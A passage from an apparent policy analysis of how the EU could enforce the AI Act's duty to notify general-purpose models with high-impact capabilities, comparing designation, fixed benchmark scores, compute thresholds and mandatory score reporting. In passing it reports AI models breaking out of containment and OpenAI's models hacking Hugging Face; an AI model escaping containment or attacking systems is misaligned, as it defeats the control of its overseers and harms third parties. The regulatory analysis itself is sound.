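Punishing the provider would still be difficult, because a fine requires intent or negligence, and a token limit that is too low gives the same score whether the provider set it carelessly or deliberately. A provider that kept the full test record, including the answers the model never finished, could much more easily show that it had made an honest mistake.

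### What testing costs

The proposal's rule of thumb allows up to $1,000 and three days' work per benchmark. Six benchmarks at those limits would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days. If the regulator changed the tests every six months, the yearly total would be $12,000 and 36 working days.

The $6,000 of testing is cheap compared with training. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $8.8 million to train, so the tests would add less than 0.1%. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would cost about $140,000, so the same tests would add about 4%, plus most of a month of one person's time. With an up-to-date filter, though, such a small model would probably fail the first benchmark and need no others. Vanschoren recommends a similar order for safety tests,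 with the expensive ones run mainly on models that have passed a capability threshold.

Using fewer problems makes a test cheaper to run but its score less precise. The proposal would cut SWE-bench Verified from 500 problems to 50, which would raise the standard error of a score near 50% from 2.2 percentage points to 7.1.

The rule of thumb also excludes some of the harder tests that a regulator might want to replace saturated ones. ARC Prize spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each run of GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness and effort setting. Three runs at the top of that range would cost nearly $150,000, a noticeable expense for a small provider.

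The adapted harness, which elicited the model's abilities better, cost less than the standard one at every effort setting. But OpenAI found the right settings for GPT-5.6 Sol only after its staff studied the model's failed attempts. A small company may have nobody with the time or experience to do that. If it also lowers the token limit to save money, it could repeat the mistake that put R1 third from last.

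## Can the duty be made definite enough to enforce?

The Commission can probably fine a provider for misjudging whether its model has high-impact capabilities, but only if the mistake was obvious. EU law allows penalties for breaking vaguely worded rules, as long as a careful company could have foreseen that its conduct would break them. A provider whose model leads most public rankings could foresee that, but a provider whose model scores close to the cutoff for high-impact capabilities, wherever that is, probably could not.

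### How vague can a rule with a fine attached be?

Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody can be held guilty of an offence for doing something that was not an offence at the time. The courts interpret this as also requiring the law to define offences clearly. The article is about criminal law, but the Court of Justice applies the same principle to large competition fines and would very likely apply it to the AI Act's fines too.

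The usual starting point is *Cantoni v France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1996. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell "medicinal products", and a French court had convicted a supermarket manager for selling goods such as vitamin C and antiseptics. The human rights court accepted that the definition had grey areas but found it clear enough. A rule can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to apply it, and the court expects particular care from professionals. AI companies are professionals too, but no court has yet interpreted "high-impact capabilities", whereas France's highest court had already taken a consistent position on products like those the manager sold.

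The lack of precedents does not fully protect a provider. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and kept records for cartels of chemical manufacturers. It sold no chemicals, and at the time the EU courts had never ruled on whether a consultancy could break the ban on cartels in this way. In 2015 the Court of Justice still upheld fines of €348,000, because the firm should have expected, if necessary after taking advice, that its conduct was illegal. In an earlier cartel case, the Commission had fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 because its own approach was new. A first fine for failing to notify a model below the compute threshold might also be symbolic.

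The Commission must also show intent or negligence. In *Intertanko* (2008), tanker owners objected to a directive that penalised pollution caused by "serious negligence", but the Court of Justice found the term precise enough. It means a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given their knowledge, abilities and situation. The AI Act does not require the negligence to be serious, so the Commission has less to prove. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 data-protection case, the Court held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise this.

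A provider with a borderline score would have a good defence under either formula, because it cannot look up how many models count as the most advanced or whether leading in one field is enough. It can, however, look up its competitors' published results and run the same tests. If it found its model ahead of every competitor and did not notify, its defence would be much weaker, unless the Commission had told it that it did not need to notify.

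Article 49 also prohibits disproportionate penalties. The maximum fine of €15 million is 75% of annual turnover for a company that turns over €20 million. The Commission could hardly impose anything near that for an honest mistake about a benchmark.

### Why companies report data breaches

Companies in the EU already have to assess themselves against other open-ended legal standards. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, a company must notify the authorities of a personal data breach unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The company judges this itself, and "risk" is hardly more precise than "high-impact capabilities". Still, the law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025.

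The data-breach rule has several features that Article 52(1) of the AI Act lacks. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the breach, so the deadline cannot pass before anyone knows. A company also cannot easily delay the deadline by being disorganised. Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020, partly for notifying late. It found that Twitter's Irish subsidiary should have known about a breach by 3 January 2019, although the subsidiary did not hear of it until 7 January. A company that decides not to notify must still document the breach so the authority can check the decision.

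The biggest difference between reporting a data breach and notifying the Commission of a model is probably what happens afterwards. A breach report may lead to an investigation, but it does not permanently subject the company to stricter rules. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model takes on the duties in Article 55 unless it can persuade the Commission that they should not apply. When in doubt, a company therefore has good reason to report a breach but keep quiet about a model.

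The Commission could copy the record-keeping fairly easily by asking for a dated note, with test results and reasoning, from every provider that decides not to notify. The AI Office already seems to expect such checks, judging by the requests for information that Mätzler describes. The note would also help an honest provider show that it had not been negligent.

### Who has to prove what

To fine a provider that fails to notify, the Commission has to prove that the model had high-impact capabilities, that this triggered the duty to notify, and that the provider was at least negligent. Article 48 of the Charter guarantees the presumption of innocence, and in competition cases the EU courts give the company the benefit of the doubt.

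The outcome for a borderline model depends on this rule. Suppose the line is at 1.00 on the combined scale from the Hobbhahn proposal, and a model scores 1.05. There is about a 65% chance that its true score is above the line, given a standard error of about 0.13 and no other information about the model. That leaves too much doubt to justify a fine. To be 95% confident, the Commission would need a score of about 1.22.

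If the same model had taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the same doubt would count against the provider, because a score of 1.05 would not help it rebut the legal presumption.

Designating the model should be easier than fining its provider. A designation is not a penalty, and when the Commission makes a complex technical assessment, the EU courts generally check only for procedural mistakes and clear errors. They can reconsider the amount of a fine from scratch. The same test results could therefore be enough to uphold a designation but not a fine.

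In either case, the provider holds most of the evidence. Only the provider knows what its internal tests showed, which settings it used and what its engineers said about the results.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is an offence in itself. Under Article 101, so is supplying incorrect information. If the duty is vague, it may be impossible to prove that a provider misjudged the frontier, but a question such as "What did the model score on GPQA-diamond, and with what token limit?" has a right answer. The Commission can fine a provider for negligently giving a wrong answer, without having to decide which models are the most advanced.

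The AI Office has sent such requests to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concern the safety of the most advanced models. Others concern copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that had not taken part in voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have a working idea of which models count as having systemic risk, even without a published list.

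The Commission can also test models itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how, and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access through an interface, or for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure hosting the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must ensure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speed requirements.

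These rules address some of the doubts about providers' own results. With the weights, the Commission can choose the token limit and the harness itself, and could train the model further to check whether it is more capable than its test scores suggest. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests, so the Commission could use hidden questions without the provider seeing them and training the next model on the answers.

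The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one, looking back at least 12 months. These checks could rule out many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because AI companies hire them for the same work. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

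The Commission may find it hard to justify testing a model below the threshold. Article 92 allows evaluations to check a provider's compliance when the information it has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of models already in the stricter class. If nobody knows whether a model is in that class, only the first purpose clearly applies. But the Commission's Service Desk does not expect a provider below the threshold to comply with the stricter duties before designation, so there is little compliance to check. Testing would be easier to justify if the Commission accepted that capability alone can trigger the duty to notify.

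The Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures sooner, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and makes a prima facie finding of infringement.

### What it has done so far

The Commission's early enforcement has concentrated on well-known companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Regnier, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model broke out of containment, and the scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's announcement, *AI Act scientific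 panel holds second regular meeting*, lists the panel's first areas of work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. It does not mention the compute threshold or the classification of models.

The unit in charge of these powers had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It has to supervise some of the richest companies in the world, so it is unlikely to give high priority to a little-known firm's model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

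In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask that the EU be given more capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. They argue that this is needed because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

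### The missing delegated act

In February 2026, the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold over adopting the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The report is based on an internal note that MLex had seen. It is unclear from the report whether "de-prioritised" meant that the Commission would not adopt the criteria that year.

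The note has been only partly accurate about what followed. The Commission adopted the regulation on enforcement procedures, the top item on the note's list, in July. The review of the threshold has produced no public delegated act, although Bertuzzi reported in April that there were calls for an update.

The criteria for systemic risk are presumably the Annex XIII criteria for designation. If so, the Commission has put off the work that matters most for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because designation is the only route it currently uses to place those models in the stricter class.

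Technical standards have not made the duty more definite. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. A delegated act adopted in mid-January 2027 might not apply until mid-April because of the period for objections, or until mid-July if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

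### Four designs and one borderline model

Take a small company that has trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. On the official test, if there is one, the model scores 1.05 and the line is at 1.00. The EU could handle this model in at least four ways:

1. Only the Commission decides who is in the class, and providers below the threshold do not have to assess themselves.
2. A delegated act sets a benchmark score, and any provider whose model reaches it with the official test code must notify.
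3. The EU lowers the compute threshold or adjusts it regularly.
4. Providers above a low level of compute must run set tests and report the scores, and the Commission decides what they mean.

| | Designation only | Fixed score | New compute threshold | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider know its duty in advance? | Yes, it has none before designation | Only once it can test the model | Yes, before training | Yes, before training |
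| Can outsiders check? | Only who has been designated | Yes, if they can use the model | Roughly, from computing bills | Yes, if they can use the model |
| Easiest way to game it | Attract little attention | Repeat the test until the score is low | Distil, or rely on inference | Test the model badly |
| Cost to a small firm | Nothing before designation | Up to about $6,000 and 18 working days | Little for counting, but the full duties above the line | Often one test, at $1,000 and three days |
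| How fast does it age? | Slowly | Within about six months | Within a year or two | Tests quickly, the compute level slowly |
| Result for this model | The Commission chooses | Notify | Depends on the new threshold | Report 1.05 and wait |

### Leaving it to the Commission

Designation alone is roughly what the Commission does now. The small company knows for certain that it has no duty until it receives a letter, and nobody can fine it for misjudging a benchmark. The Commission also does not have to settle whether 1.05 is really above 1.00. It can consider the other criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of business users, and designate the model if the criteria together justify it.

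A team of 36 may not notice the model, but frontier-level models are rarely secret because companies advertise their scores. Others can also flag a model. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, national authorities can ask the Commission to act, companies that build on a model can complain, and the scientific panel can issue alerts.

That answer works much better after release than before it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them within hours, and a designation three months later will not get them back. The Commission could not easily use its interim measures, because they require an infringement, and a company with no duty to notify does not infringe anything by keeping quiet. Incident reports would also come too late, and may not come at all. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that the Act covered the incident in which OpenAI's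 models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but may not cover future ones.

### An official score

With a fixed score, regulators no longer have to judge how capable the model actually is. The duty applies if the model scores 1.00 or more when the official code is run on the official questions. Our small company's model scored 1.05, so the company must notify, and it can no longer argue that a different set of questions might have put the score below 1.00.

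The model's answers still vary from run to run. In the earlier example, fixing the questions and averaging three runs reduced the error on GPQA-diamond from 3.6 points to 1.1. If the total error shrinks in the same proportion, it falls from 0.13 to about 0.04. A model that averages 1.05 would then reach the line in about nine out of ten official tests.

The company could still escape the duty by repeating the whole test and filing a score below 1.00. If it runs the test ten times, it has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one such score. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to register the test before starting it and by counting only the first official result.

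A better fix might be to set the score that triggers notification below the score that puts a model in the class. If a model enters the class at 1.00, notification could start at 0.78, which leaves the 0.22 margin needed for 95% confidence. Few models that belong in the class would then go unreported by chance. Providers of some weaker models would have to notify unnecessarily, so this only makes sense if notifying does not immediately bring the full duties.

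Hobbhahn and colleagues designed such a test, although they leave its legal form to the regulator. The main objection is that benchmarks age faster than the EU can legislate. They recommend revising the test every six months, but the period for objections to a delegated act can take up all of that time. The Commission could keep to a schedule more easily if the delegated act fixed only the method. For example, the act could set the cutoff at a certain distance below the best model on a public index, and the AI Office could publish the current figure every quarter. A provider could then check on any day whether it had to notify. The Commission would have to define the method carefully, because it cannot use a delegated act to hand decisions of substance to a private organisation that controls the index.

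### Moving the compute threshold

A compute threshold is the easiest of the four for a company to apply, because the company knows its duty before it trains anything. Outsiders can check it to some extent. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, and a cloud company that rented out the chips will have billing records for them. Ansari rates such records as usable for monitoring today, but they do not cover chips that a company owns, and they are too imprecise to distinguish 9 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.1 × 10^25. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify the compute that companies report.

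Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to keep covering models with the capabilities that took 10^25 FLOP to train in August 2024, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, it would now be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and at a tenfold gain about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If it is meant to follow the models at the frontier, it has to rise with the compute used to train them. Doubling every six months since August 2024 would put it at about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

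Most of the political pressure is to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 with periodic reviews, and France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold. Raising it would relieve companies whose models are no longer remarkable. It would also remove the presumption from most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, if McCandlish's statement about their training compute is right. The small company's model would be even further below the threshold.

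Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 would catch the model, but also every ordinary model of the same size. Few people seem to be asking for a lower threshold for all models. Pistillo and Villalobos come closest, with lower thresholds for models distilled or expanded from others. The best defence of a low threshold is that it only creates a presumption, which the provider of a mediocre model can rebut by submitting its scores. But while the Commission considers those scores, the full duties apply, and a small firm may not be able to afford them.

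Regular adjustment has broader support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025)* calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends mechanisms for updating the numbers and, if needed, replacing the metric. But no single compute threshold will solve the problem here. The borderline model is unusually capable for its training compute, and a threshold set at any level treats it the same as every other model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

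### Reporting scores without judging them

Under the fourth design, the small company runs the set tests, sends the Commission its score of 1.05 with the full records, and waits. It can certainly do this, and it does not have to decide whether its model is one of the most advanced. If it does not report, or reports false numbers, the offence is clear enough for a fine. The measurement error remains, but the Commission has to deal with it, and can test the model again with better access than any outsider has.

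Heim and Koessler made the general case for this in a 2024 paper on compute thresholds, arguing that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what a company must do. The California report's "trust but verify" approach is broadly similar, since it combines company disclosure with independent checks.

The main objection is that this would create a lot of paperwork for companies whose models are far from the frontier. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more, and another 126 that might have been. Running six benchmarks on all 327 at the proposed cost limits would cost about $2 million. With an up-to-date filter, most would stop after the first benchmark. Running that benchmark on all 327 would cost about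 $330,000 and take about 1,000 working days, or three days per model. That is a small sum for the industry, and three days of work is tolerable even for a small firm. The AI Office would receive about nine reports for each member of the 36-person unit, and most would be short.

Setting the trigger at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^23 would reduce the number of reports, but it would have to be lowered sooner. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model as good as the small company's would need less than 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months and less than 10^23 after 3.4 years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, those times shorten to 7 months and 1.6 years. Another advantage of 10^23 is that providers already know it as the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models.

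Weak elicitation is the more serious worry. A company that wants a low score can still test its model badly, and an official token limit might help it do so, as DeepSeek-R1's result showed. The company gains less from this than it would under a fixed cutoff score, because no particular score keeps its model out of the class. It also does not know which models the Commission will retest. The Commission could choose some at random and others because the company advertises better results than it filed.

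### How much of this needs a new law?

The Commission could get quite close to the fourth design without amending the Act. Under Article 53, providers must already document each general-purpose model's testing and "the results of its evaluation", and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, and the Commission can amend it by delegated act. The Commission could therefore specify a set of tests in the annex and send every provider above a chosen level of compute the same request under Article 91. A provider might object that the Commission is using documentation rules to create a reporting duty, but would still have to answer the request in the meantime.

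The open-source exemption could leave some providers out. This is a limited problem because anyone, including the AI Office, can download and test an open model once it is released. But exempt providers would not have to notify the Office before release, when a warning would be most useful.

On the plain wording of the Act, the stricter duties begin when the model has the capabilities, and a delegated act could not change that. The small company could report 1.05 on time and learn a year later that Article 55 had applied to it all along. The Commission could promise not to fine anyone for that period, and a court would probably hold it to the promise. To remove the risk entirely, the legislators would have to amend the Act so that a model below the compute threshold enters the class only when the Commission decides that it does.
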